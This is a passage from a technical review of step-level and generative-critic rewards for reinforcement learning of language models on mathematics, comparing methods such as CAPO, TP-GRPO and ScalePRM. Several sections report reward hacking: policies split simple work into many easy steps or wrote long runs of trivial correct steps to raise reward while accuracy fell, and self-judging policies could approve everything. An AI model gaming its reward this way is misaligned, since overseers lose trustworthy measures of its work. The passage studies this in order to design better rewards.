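Here x is the problem, s is the solution so far, and the sum runs over every possible rationale z. This sum is intractable, but averaging the probabilities from sampled rationales estimates it. If six samples give 0.98 and two give 0.03, the average is 0.74. A vote share estimates the same quantity a little less precisely, because it replaces each probability with a 1 or a 0.

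Eight critiques still give only a rough estimate of how often the critic approves a step. If the true rate is 75%, the share of approvals among eight critiques has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so five or seven approvals would be unsurprising. A majority vote records only whether that share is above one half.

Xiong and colleagues tried majority voting with their 7B judge, and eight votes raised its best ProcessBench score from 61.9 to 64.1. The gains with their other two labelling rules were 2.0 and 1.3 points. They suggest that voting helped so little because there are only two possible verdicts. When a model solves a problem, its wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with 40% of the votes. A judge that is right about a step 40% of the time gives the same wrong verdict the other 60% of the time, and more votes make that verdict more likely to win.

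The judge's training may be another reason. Reinforcement learning had made its verdicts more uniform, and eight identical votes are no better than one.

Khalifa and colleagues saw a larger effect when they averaged the scores from four critiques instead of taking a majority. With their 1.5B critic guiding a search for solutions to MATH problems, this raised accuracy by more than five percentage points. The two results are hard to compare because the critic was smaller and the measure was different. The team also tried extending a single critique by prompting the critic to verify its work again. For the same number of tokens, this worked about as well as sampling separate critiques, though separate critiques did slightly better in some cases. Both methods increase the compute needed for training.

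### Does a score of 0.75 mean 75%?

A score is calibrated if it matches how often steps with that score are correct, so about three quarters of the steps that score 0.75 should be correct. None of the conversions guarantees calibration. In the example, a vote share of 0.75 means only that six of the eight critiques approved the step, which is invalid.

Khalifa and colleagues observed that scores taken from tokens such as "yes" and "no" tend to cluster near 0 and 1. They attributed this partly to language models' general overconfidence and partly to the tokens themselves, whose probabilities are usually very high or very low. They did not measure how closely the scores matched the actual share of correct steps.

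Reinforcement learning on verdicts can push scores further towards the extremes. Suppose a judge knows only that steps of a certain kind have a positive label 70% of the time. If it answers "Positive" in 70% of its critiques, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always answers "Positive", its average reward is 0.7. The reward therefore favours a vote share of 1 over one that matches the true probability.

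Researchers can correct a score if they have labelled steps to compare it with. If 60% of the steps that score around 0.75 are correct, researchers can replace 0.75 with 0.60. The correction may stop working once training changes the kinds of steps the policy writes. The corrected score also depends on what the labels measure. For example, a score calibrated to Monte Carlo labels could be close to 1 for Solution A's first step.

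### Missing verdicts and ties

A program also needs a rule for critiques without a readable verdict. Suppose that of eight critiques, six approve a step, one rejects it, and one has no verdict. Counting the missing verdict as a rejection gives a reward of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and leaving it out gives 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86. If steps that are hard to check produce more missing verdicts, counting these as rejections penalises such steps even when they are correct. Leaving them out gives a step a higher reward when the critic fails to reach a verdict than when it rejects the step.

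Li and colleagues treat a missing critic score differently from a score of zero, so a technical failure can lower the reward more than the worst possible grade. Their reward gives the critic's score a weight of 0.4, a ranking by several judge models 0.3, and the consistency of the agent's task list 0.3. If the critic gives every step the lowest grade and the other two scores are perfect, the reward is 0.6. If the critic returns no valid score, they ignore the other two scores, and the reward is at most 0.1.

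Li and colleagues also keep the policy from gaining reward by leaving out something that would score badly. When an agent omits a required task list, its weight goes to the other two scores. If both of those are 0.8, the reward would be 0.8, whereas a task list that scored zero would lower it to 0.56. They therefore multiply the reward by at most 0.7 when the list is missing, which makes it at most 0.56 in this example.

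If eight votes split four to four, a majority rule gives no answer, while a vote share gives 0.5. If every solution in a group gets the same score, GRPO has no learning signal. These group ties happen more often with parsed verdicts than with probabilities, but a finer score can break a tie by chance. In a group of two, GRPO's standardisation turns scores of 0.99 and 0.98 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as it would for scores of 1 and 0.

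### Matching a critique to places in the solution

StepWiser's judge writes a separate critique for each step, so each verdict applies to a known step. A critic that reads a whole solution at once needs fewer calls, but a program must then match each remark to the step it concerns.

The critic trained by Khalifa and colleagues goes through the steps by number and puts a boxed verdict after each one, so a program can match verdicts to steps. But the verdicts are not independent, because they all come from the same text. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once the critic had rejected one step, it was more likely to reject the steps after it.

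A critic can also name only the first wrong step, as ProcessBench requires. The reward can then be 1 for each step before the error and 0 for the error and every step after it. Solution A would score 0, 0 and 0 under this rule, although its second and third steps are valid and correct numbered verdicts would give 0, 1 and 1. The rule makes sense when later steps build on the error, but rewriting 1/2 as 2/4 doesn't depend on it. The rule also penalises later steps that correct the mistake. Leaving the later steps out of the update avoids these problems, but then those steps don't train the policy.

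A critic can also quote just part of a step. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o critique model outputs and list the phrases it considered good or poor, then trained an 8B model to do the same. Each token in a good phrase receives a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and all other tokens 0. In Solution B, such a critic could quote only "3/8", and the rest of the step would receive 0.

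Wang and colleagues used these rewards in PPO, which discounts a reward according to how many tokens later it arrives. With a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a reward placed on a phrase counts 2.8 times as much for that phrase as the same reward given 20 tokens later, at the end of the text.

The method was tested on summaries, computer programs and answers to questions, but not on step-by-step mathematics. The critic's accuracy in finding poor phrases varied widely by task. For programs, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor were also marked as poor in the reference labels, and it found 71% of the tokens that those labels marked as poor. For answers to questions, the figures were only 46% and 22%, so more than half of the negative rewards went to tokens that the reference labels did not mark as poor.

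Even an accurate critic cannot always show where a problem is by quoting the text. In Solution A, the fraction "2/4" appears in two steps, so quoting it alone would not identify which step is meant. A critic also cannot quote something that is missing. In one example from the paper, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry about rejection, but the phrases listed as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Penalising those words does not teach the policy to mention the worry.

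### Dividing a solution's advantage among its steps

A critic can also assess a solution against several criteria and cite the steps that decided each one. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks in simulated apps, and it never checks whether the task succeeded. A judge model writes criteria for each task, such as whether the agent used only the user's own playlists. It then marks whether each attempt passes each criterion and lists the steps responsible. If an attempt passes p criteria and fails f, its reward is (p − f) ÷ (p + f). GRPO turns the rewards of six attempts at the same task into advantages.

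The citations determine how much of an attempt's advantage each step receives. A step's quality Q is the share of the criteria citing it that passed, and a step without citations gets the average quality of the cited ones. The advantage of every token in the step is then

a = A × N × w ÷ (n × W)

where A is the attempt's advantage, n is the number of tokens in the step, N is the number in all steps together, and W is the sum of the weights w. The weight is Q if A is positive and 1 − Q if A is negative. Good steps therefore take most of the credit in an above-average attempt, and bad steps take most of the blame in a below-average one. Added up over all tokens, the advantages come to A × N, the same total as in ordinary GRPO. Dividing by n keeps a step from gaining influence by being long.

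Gandhi and colleagues trace one logged attempt with seven steps. The attempt passed two criteria and failed three, which gave it a reward of −0.2. Its advantage was still positive because the average reward in its group was lower.

| Step | Citing criteria passed | Citing criteria failed | Quality | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 each | 0 | 1.00 | 23% each |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
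| 4 and 6 | 1 each | 2 each | 0.33 | 8% each |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14% |

The weights are never negative, so a step's credit never has the opposite sign to the attempt's advantage. This limits the harm from a wrong citation, since a good step in an above-average attempt can lose its credit but is never penalized. The drawback is that the update made steps 4 and 6 more likely, even though most of the criteria citing them had failed. If every criterion citing a step in an above-average attempt fails, the step receives no credit, but the update still does not discourage it.

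The median step has only one citation, so a single verdict often sets a step's quality at 0 or 1. In 48.1% of attempts, the citations gave no reason to prefer one step over another, because the judge's verdicts all agreed or no usable criterion was left.

The policy can also be its own judge, but it tends to pass criteria that a stronger judge would fail. Gandhi and colleagues therefore ran the policy as judge three times and counted a criterion as passed only if all three runs passed it. If each run has an independent 75% chance of passing a criterion, this rule passes it 42% of the time, compared with 84% under a majority vote.

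With the stronger judge, step credit raised the share of test tasks completed from 82.1% to 85.3%, and from 59.3% to 61.5% on a harder set. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so part of the gain could be due to chance. They also point out that better results do not prove that credit was assigned to the right steps.

### Tracing a verdict back to the tokens

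Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, assign credit to tokens without asking the judge for citations. Their judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy. It reads an answer and a criterion, then writes "True" or "False". For each token in the answer, they compute

b = g · e

where e is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the verdict with respect to e. The result approximates how far that log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the embedding. A softmax function then turns the values of b into shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the reward.

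Suppose a three-token answer receives a reward of 1 and its tokens have b values of 2, 1 and 0. With a softmax temperature of 1, the tokens' shares of the reward are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Zhang and colleagues add the shares of all later tokens to each token's share, which gives 1, 0.33 and 0.09. They then subtract the average of these sums over every token in the group. If the only other answer also has three tokens and receives no reward, the average is 0.24. The last token of the successful answer has a negative advantage, partly because there are no later shares to add to its own.

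The method has two limits as a source of step rewards. First, only a "True" verdict produces a reward to divide, so a failed criterion doesn't show where the error is, although a criterion that describes a fault and carries negative points can get around this. Second, the judge writes no rationale. If it did, much of a token's influence on the verdict might pass through the rationale, and a gradient computed with the rationale's words fixed would miss that influence.

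Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5B policy on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. It scored 39.5 with one reward per answer and 44.5 with token rewards. When they split the reward among tokens according to the gradient's size but not its direction, the policy scored 38.7 with one measure of size and 38.0 with another, both lower than with a single reward. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, the choice of split mattered less, and all three ways of splitting the reward beat the single reward by about two points.

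### What a single number leaves out

A critic might report that the first step of Solution A has the right value but uses the wrong method. If value and method count equally, the step scores 0.5, the same as a step the critic cannot decide about. Averaging over steps loses more information. Li and colleagues average their step scores into one reward per attempt, so an attempt with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1 gets 0.67 if it has three steps and 0.90 if it has ten.

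In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single reward hides opposing judgements. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. The share of answers with at least one criterion pointing the opposite way from the overall advantage reached 54.6% in medicine and 50.4% in science.

Their method calculates a separate credit for each criterion:

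credit = s × (z − m) ÷ S

Here s is the number of points the criterion is worth, and S is the total positive points available. The judge sets z to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and m is the average of z over the group. Suppose there are two criteria worth one point each, and half the answers in the group meet each one. An answer that meets only the first has credits of +0.25 and −0.25. These add up to zero, so the policy would learn nothing from this answer if it were trained on the sum.

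Zhu and colleagues instead spread each credit over the tokens it seems to concern. They compare the policy's predictions for each next token with and without the criterion in the prompt, and give more weight to tokens where the predictions change more. The weights average 1 for each criterion. Suppose an answer earns a credit of 0.25 for a criterion it met and −0.25 for one it missed. A token with weights of 1.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second receives 0.25 × 1.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35. With the weights swapped, it receives −0.35. Unlike in DRACO, good and bad parts of the same answer can therefore receive credits of opposite sign.

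Across seven benchmarks, this raised the average score to 64.5, from 60.3 with a single reward. Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each answer, which kept the sizes of the rewards but changed which tokens received them. The average fell to 53.1, below the model's score of 55.3 before training. This result is better evidence that placement matters than the higher score alone, though it does not show that the original placement was right for every token.

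Even a score assigned to the right step omits the critic's correction. A critique of Solution B's last step might explain that the denominators should not be added and that the sum is 3/4. A reward of −1 on "3/8" makes that answer less likely but does not favour 3/4 over any other answer, so the policy has to find 3/4 by sampling. In CTRL, the model that revised the program received the text of the critique, so it could use the correction directly.

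## Does rewarding steps beat checking only the final answer?

In early 2025, DeepSeek's report on training its reasoning model R1 listed process reward models among the methods that had not worked. DeepSeek gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to label, because models label them unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a policy learns to exploit the step rewards, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the training. DeepSeek instead trained R1's reasoning mainly by checking final answers, and many other groups did the same.

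He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, treat these objections as limits of discriminative PRMs and as a reason for the later interest in generative ones. But a generative critic does not automatically solve the problem. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to reward steps in linear algebra and logical inference. The researchers split solutions by sentence, by line and by explicit tags, and took rewards from a language model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes, and even the plausible rewards were specific to one task.

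Other researchers have reported gains from step rewards with a critic that stays fixed during training. The critic uses extra compute, so a fair comparison would give the outcome-only run an equal amount for more solutions or longer training. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so confirming a small gain takes several runs with different random seeds. Most of these experiments train Qwen models, some of which have improved at mathematics even with random rewards, so the results may not hold for other models.

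### One critic and four reward formulas

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested several rewards from the same critic in *SPARK*, another title for the *ScalePRM* paper. They first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 113,000 problems with solutions from a larger model, which taught it to put tags around each step and around the final answer. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, sampling 16 solutions to each. The critic was their 14B model trained on majority votes among critiques, so its rewards did not depend on known answers. The RLVR run used known answers instead.

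The critic judges each step and then says "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer is correct. In the formulas below, y is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and k is the number of steps the critic accepts out of n. A is the advantage that GRPO calculates from y alone. The last two columns apply each formula to a group containing only Solutions A and B from the fraction example, assuming the critic judges every step and both answers correctly.

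| Reward | Formula | Advantages in Solution A, steps 1 to 3 | Advantages in Solution B, steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | reward = y | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Step averaging | reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Selective advantage | advantage = A if the step's verdict agrees with the sign of A, otherwise 0 | 0, +1, +1 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Global step reward | advantage = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × S | +0.80, +1.08, +0.94 | −0.80, −0.94, −1.08 |

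In all four, a solution gets a verdict reward of zero if it breaks the format rules, which require exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

Step averaging gives Solution A a reward of 0.87 and Solution B a reward of 0.27, but GRPO's standardisation turns these into the same +1 and −1 as before. In a larger group, the step scores can change the solutions' relative advantages, but every step within a solution still gets the same advantage.

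Selective advantage does separate the steps, withholding credit from the invalid cancelling in Solution A and blame from the two valid steps in Solution B. But it never reverses the sign of a step's advantage, so the policy does not learn from this group to avoid the cancelling.

The global step reward comes from RL Tango, Zha and colleagues' method for training the critic alongside the policy. Each correct step earns 1/n and each incorrect one −1/n. The formula standardises these values across all the steps in the group, and S is the sum of the standardised values for a step and every step after it. The cancelling in Solution A therefore still gets substantial credit, though less than the steps that follow. The valid second step in Solution B gets more blame than the first, because the first step's credit counts only towards the first step's sum.

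### Gains from the final verdict

In their main comparison, Rahman and colleagues used only the critic's final verdict as the reward. They tested the policies on six sets of problems, with one attempt at each problem:

| Test set | Before reinforcement learning | Known answers (RLVR) | Critic without rationales | Critic with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.0 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
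| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| MinervaMath | 34.2 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Average | 34.5 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 47.4 |

Training with the critic with rationales beat training on known answers (RLVR) on every test set, by 3.5 points on average. Some of the margins are tiny. Each set from AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems, so a lead of 3.3 points is a single problem. Rahman and colleagues also sampled 16 solutions to each problem and measured the share that were right, which is a steadier measure. Averaged over the six sets, the critic with rationales scored 45.2% and RLVR 41.4%, so the lead does not depend on a few lucky answers. The critic without rationales, which tied with RLVR in the table, scored slightly lower at 40.3%.

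The researchers compared the reward formulas by their average accuracy on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, as shown in the training curves. These figures are lower than the table's values for the same test sets, so they can be compared with each other but not with the table.

| Reward | Average accuracy on the curves |
|---|---|
| Random | 29.67% |
| Critic that judges only the answer | 33.53% |
| Critic without rationales, final verdict | 34.0% |
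| Known answers (RLVR) | 38% |
| Critic with rationales, final verdict | 41.13% |
| Critic with rationales, global step reward | 41.19% |
| Critic with rationales, selective advantage | 44.0% |

With this critic, step averaging did worst of the four formulas because the policy learned to split simple work into many easy steps. Selective advantage led to the same behaviour unless the researchers added a penalty for extra steps.

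The best step-level reward beat RLVR by 6.0 points, but rewarding only the critic's final verdict accounted for 3.13 of those points. In the six-set comparison, the final verdict accounted for the whole gain. Although the critic reads the steps, the final-verdict reward gives every token in a solution the same advantage. Much of the evidence for this critic therefore doesn't show that rewarding steps separately helps.

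A critic that always judged the final answer correctly would give the same rewards as RLVR, apart from the format rules. The critic-trained policy's higher score must therefore come from the critic's disagreements with the answer key, from the format rules, or from chance. Some disagreements could help. For example, if the critic rejects Solution A because of its invalid cancelling, the policy gets no reward for reaching a right answer by a bad method. Counting such cases during training would show whether they explain the gain.

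### A better benchmark score and a worse reward

The critic without rationales scored higher on ProcessBench than the critic with them (67.5 against 65.7), but its rewards gave worse results on the curves (34.0% against 41.13%). Its rewards also gave worse results in the six-set table, by a smaller margin of 3.3 points.

The policy never receives the critic's rationales, and in this comparison each solution earns only a 1 or a 0. Rationales can therefore help only by changing which solutions the critic accepts, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that they provide richer feedback.

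ProcessBench tests how well a critic locates errors in other models' solutions, but the reward required a reliable "Yes" or "No" about the final answer, on solutions from a policy that kept changing. A critic that works through each step in writing may judge unfamiliar solutions more reliably, or may be harder for the policy to mislead. Of the two critics without rationales, one judged only the answer and the other judged every step first, yet their policies differed by less than half a point. This small difference supports the idea that writing rationales is what matters here.

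These results have weaknesses that limit the comparison. The critic wrote a rationale for every sampled solution, about 272,000 in one pass through the training problems, while RLVR only compared answers. Rahman and colleagues did not give RLVR an equivalent amount of extra compute. They also report one result for each reward rather than a spread over several training runs. The policy, the critic and the model that labelled the critic's training data all belong to the Qwen family. The random-reward run stayed at its starting level, so this policy probably would not have improved with just any reward, but that does not show that another family of models would benefit.

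### Lowering the reward of flawed steps

In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CTRL, kept the known answers and added a critic to assign the reward more precisely. They also trained policies from two model families, so their experiment usefully complements ScalePRM.

Their critic is a general-purpose model with no extra training, Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen policies and Llama-3-70B for the Llama ones. It sees the correct answer and the whole solution, split at blank lines, and lists the incorrect steps. The prompt tells it not to reject a step merely because it uses a wrong result from an earlier one. Each token then receives

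reward = 2 × v − e

where v is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and e is 1 if the token belongs to a step that the critic rejected. In Solution A, the cancelling earns 1 and the two valid steps earn 2. In Solution B, the valid steps earn 0 and the last step earns −1.

CAPO standardises these rewards over all the tokens in the group. With only these two solutions and steps of equal length, the advantages are 0.30, 1.21 and 1.21 in Solution A, and −0.60, −0.60 and −1.51 in Solution B. The invalid cancelling still becomes more likely, though by much less than under GRPO. If every solution in the group had the right answer, GRPO would have no learning signal, but CAPO would make the flawed steps less likely. Another method, VeriGate, uses step scores only when answer checking gives no signal.

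The weights of 2 and 1 give any step in a successful solution a higher reward than any step in a failed one. With a penalty of 2, a flawed step in a successful solution would earn 0, the same as a valid step in a failed one. With a penalty of 5, it would earn −3. When Xie and colleagues tried a penalty of 5 on their 1.5B policy, solutions became longer and the average reward per token rose while accuracy fell, because the policy learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps, which earned more than solving problems. Penalties of 0.1, 1 and 2 gave average mathematics scores within one point of each other, so the exact penalty mattered less than avoiding one that was too large.

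The table gives each policy's average mathematics score. Not all policies were tested on the same problems, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, known answers | GRPO, generative judge of answers | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, all four critiques agree | CAPO, at least two of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
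| Llama 3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

The best version of CAPO beats GRPO in every row. The largest gain, 3.6 points for the 7B Qwen policy, is spread over three of the four test sets. A generative judge of answers also adds a language model to the training loop, but it gives every token in a solution the same reward. On this policy, it did no better than checking against known answers, which suggests that CAPO's gain came from judging steps.

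Weak baselines make this result less convincing. The Qwen policies started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned models in the table's second column. Compared with those models, GRPO did not improve the 7B policy and made the 1.5B policy worse. Beating that baseline doesn't show that a method would beat a well-tuned one. One possible cause is the low learning rate, which was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7B policy. Rahman and colleagues used a rate 50 times as high, and RLVR raised their policy's average by more than nine points. Their policy and training problems were also different, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation.

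The gain for the 3B Llama policy also comes entirely from AMC 2023, a small set of competition problems, where the score rose from 16.9 to 26.8. On the other three test sets together, CAPO averaged 22.7 and GRPO 23.2. With a single critique, CAPO also scored below GRPO for this policy on the average across all four test sets. The 1B Llama policy gives some independent support, since it improved by 2.3 points when all four critiques had to agree, but it started from a very low score. On questions outside mathematics, CAPO improved the 1B policy's scores by up to 3.5 points and made little difference to the 7B Qwen policy.

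Choosing the best voting rule after seeing the scores also favours CAPO. Requiring all four critiques to agree on an error worked best for the two smaller policies, while accepting any error reported by at least two critiques worked best for the two larger ones. A researcher starting on a new policy would not know which rule to use.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the critic needs the correct answer. On the 7B Qwen policy, with the rule that all four critiques must agree, the mathematics score was 33.1 with the answer and 32.4 without it. This 0.7-point drop is about as large as the 0.6-point difference between the 33.1 and the 33.7 reported for the same setup in their main comparison. Both versions still scored above GRPO's 31.2. The critic's knowledge may come mostly from its size, since it has about ten times as many parameters as the largest policy.

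The critic's size also makes the computation unequal. CAPO samples 16 solutions to each problem and obtains four critiques of each solution, so a model with at least 70 billion parameters generates 64 critiques per problem. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs, which do not measure how much results would vary between separate training runs.

### Using signs of error in the solution

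Rewarding steps is harder when the policy is a reasoning model, which writes long exploratory work, often with false starts and corrections, before a short final solution. A critic that penalises every mistake might teach the policy to stop exploring. Judging every line correctly could also require the critic to solve the problem itself.

He et al. designed TP-GRPO to avoid both problems, in a paper later titled *Smarter Not Harder*. Their critic is Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model that they prompt but do not train. It looks for evidence of mistakes in the text, using a procedure that depends on whether the final answer was right.

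If the final answer is right, the critic finds places where the policy flags its own error, often with words such as "wait". It traces each error back to the step that caused it, then judges the steps in between. Steps that flag and correct the error count as correct, so the method does not penalise self-correction.

If the answer was wrong, the critic compares the exploratory work with the final solution. The method penalizes work that reappears in the final solution, because that work must contain or depend on the mistake. It doesn't penalize work that the policy abandoned, since that work might have been sound.

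Neighbouring steps with the same status then become one unit, which the researchers call a thought. This makes the exact boundaries between steps less important and stops the policy from earning extra reward by repeating correct steps. The advantages are:

| Kind of thought | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Correct, in a solution with the right answer | A |
| Incorrect, in a solution with the right answer | A − α × p |
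| Used in the final solution, which has the wrong answer | A |
| Abandoned, in a solution with the wrong answer | 0 |

Here A is the ordinary GRPO advantage, p is the share of solutions in the group with the right answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 1 and two of eight solutions are right, each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73, and a false start in one of them gets 1.48. If six of eight are right, the advantage is 0.58, and a false start gets −0.17. The policy can therefore still explore on problems it rarely solves, but it learns to avoid false starts on problems it usually solves.

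This design would miss the invalid step in Solution A. The solution never flags cancelling the 6s as a mistake, and its answer is right, so the text gives the critic no sign of an error. TP-GRPO can make a policy more efficient by discouraging mistakes that the policy already flags in its own output, but it offers little protection against bad methods that the output treats as valid.

He and colleagues tested it on two policies of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, which learned to reason from R1's outputs:

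| | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.06 | 63.80 |
| GRPO, known answers | 49.64 after 850 steps | 65.34 after 400 steps |
| TP-GRPO | 50.10 after 140 steps | 67.23 after 214 steps |

The figures are average scores on five sets of mathematics problems. A "step" is one update of the policy, using five problems with eight solutions to each. The 1.5B policy did slightly better with 700 training problems under TP-GRPO than with 4,250 under GRPO, and the 7B policy did almost two points better under TP-GRPO with about half as many problems as under GRPO.

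Per solution used in training, TP-GRPO improved the 1.5B policy nearly eight times as much as GRPO did. But TP-GRPO samples enough solutions for 50 updates at a time and discards those that receive no step rewards. This comparison leaves out the discarded solutions and the critic's several calls for each solution, so it does not show whether TP-GRPO saves any computation.

Discarding solutions also complicates the comparison of scores, because it changes which solutions the policy learns from and GRPO did not use the same filter. Part of the benefit might come from selecting solutions rather than from rewarding steps within them. Training with the same filter but only outcome rewards would separate the two effects.

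For the 1.5B policy, TP-GRPO leads by only 0.46 points in the table. He and colleagues chose the version from update 140 because a later one, which peaked higher on AIME 2024, showed little improvement on AIME 2025. Both are test sets, so the choice gave TP-GRPO an advantage that may be as large as its lead. The result for the 7B policy is stronger, though the researchers made only five attempts at each problem on three test sets and one on the other two. They report no spread across training seeds for either result, and both policies are built on Qwen models.

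Changing the critic model had little effect. From a starting score of 49.3, the 1.5B policy's average on four of the test sets rose to 51.6 with Qwen3-32B as the critic, 51.3 with a 4B model from the same family, and 51.1 with Google's Gemma-3-12B. This fits the researchers' claim that their critic mainly has to understand a solution, not solve the problem. The filter, which every version shares, could also account for part of the gain.

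Policies trained much longer with outcome rewards scored higher than the TP-GRPO policies that started from the same models. DeepScaleR reached 56.78 from the 1.5B model after 1,750 updates of at least 128 problems each, and Skywork-OR1 reached 72.62 from the 7B model, also with much more training. TP-GRPO's advantage is therefore an early lead, and it is unknown whether it would keep that lead with as much training or end at the same level.

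### Choosing solutions for fine-tuning

Xiong and colleagues used the StepWiser judge to improve a policy without reinforcement learning. Their 7B Qwen policy generated several solutions to each problem, and they kept only those with the right answer. The judge scored every chunk of these solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the solution with the highest average score for each problem.

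Every candidate had the right answer, so an answer checker could not tell them apart. Any benefit over choosing by final answer must come from the quality of the solutions, which makes this a clean test of whether step scores contain extra information.

| Method of selection | MATH-500 | 1,000 held-out problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.6 | 44.6 | 60.1 |
| Right answer only | 76.6 | 45.2 | 60.9 |
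| Best discriminative judge | 78.2 | 45.7 | 61.9 |
| Best StepWiser judge | 79.4 | 46.7 | 63.0 |

The best StepWiser judge used effective-reward labels, and the versions with the other two kinds of label averaged 62.5 and 62.9. All three versions beat all three discriminative judges, so StepWiser's advantage over them does not depend on picking the best label rule. The best version solved 14 more of the 500 MATH problems and 15 more of the 1,000 held-out problems than selection by answer alone.

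The StepWiser judge adds 2.1 points over selecting solutions by final answer alone, and a discriminative judge adds 1.0. About half of the gain therefore comes from having step scores at all, and the rest from using a judge that reasons and is trained with reinforcement learning. The judge's training labels came from rollouts by the same policy, so it may favour solutions in a style that this policy can complete reliably. That would help the policy solve problems even if the chosen steps were no more valid.

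The two methods did not use equal compute. Selecting solutions by their final answer needs no judge, while labelling the chunks to train StepWiser took about 14 days on eight GPUs. With that much compute, the researchers could have sampled far more solutions or collected correct answers to more problems. They tested one 7B Qwen policy with a single attempt at each problem, and did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds in this comparison. The policy also could not adapt its solutions to the judge's scores, which it would do in reinforcement learning.

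## How is a policy trained to check and correct its own steps?

Researchers use self-verification in three ways. They train it as a skill alongside problem solving, hoping that a policy that can recognise wrong answers will write fewer of them. They use it to guide revision, so the policy tries again after finding a mistake. They also use the policy's verdicts as rewards for its own steps or solutions.

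The methods below mostly serve the first two purposes. They all rely on an anchor, a source of truth outside the policy, such as a known answer or an expert's grade. The anchor determines whether a self-check earns a reward, so the policy earns more by judging accurately. If the policy's own verdict were the reward, the policy could earn more by approving everything, and training could collapse.

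During reinforcement learning, none of these anchors provides a label for each reasoning step, so the policy can learn to judge steps only from labels on whole answers or whole proofs.

### Solving a problem and then grading the solution

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, train a policy to solve problems and check its solutions in the same update. Their method, RISE, works as follows:

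1. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. A solution earns 1 if its answer is right and in the required box, −0.5 if the boxed answer is wrong, and −1 if there is no box.
3. A fixed prompt shows the policy one of its solutions along with these scoring rules. The policy writes a critique and predicts the solution's score.
4. The program compares the prediction with the actual score. The check earns 1 if they match, −0.5 if they differ, and −1 if the prediction isn't in a box.
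5. PPO updates the policy on the solutions and the checks together, with about one checking prompt for every eight problems.

In the fraction example, Solution B receives −0.5 because its answer is 3/8. A check that predicts −0.5 receives 1, even if its critique marks the wrong step as the error. Solution A receives 1 because its answer is right, so RISE penalises a check that marks cancelling the 6s as an error and predicts −0.5. RISE gives one reward per solution and one per check, and it trains the policy to predict the result of answer checking rather than to judge steps.

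The researchers compared RISE with ordinary training on known answers, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. At 7B, the share of correct checks rose from 46.6% to 69.2%. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because a policy can score well by giving every solution the same verdict. The last column below shows the accuracy on each test set of always giving whichever verdict is right more often, calculated from the share of problems that the RISE policy solved. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer was in a box.

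| Test set | Problems solved, RISE | Correct checks, known answers only | Correct checks, RISE | Better fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 74.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 72.5 | 55.9 |
| Minerva | 34.6 | 37.3 | 48.6 | 65.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7 | 41.6 | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| Average | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

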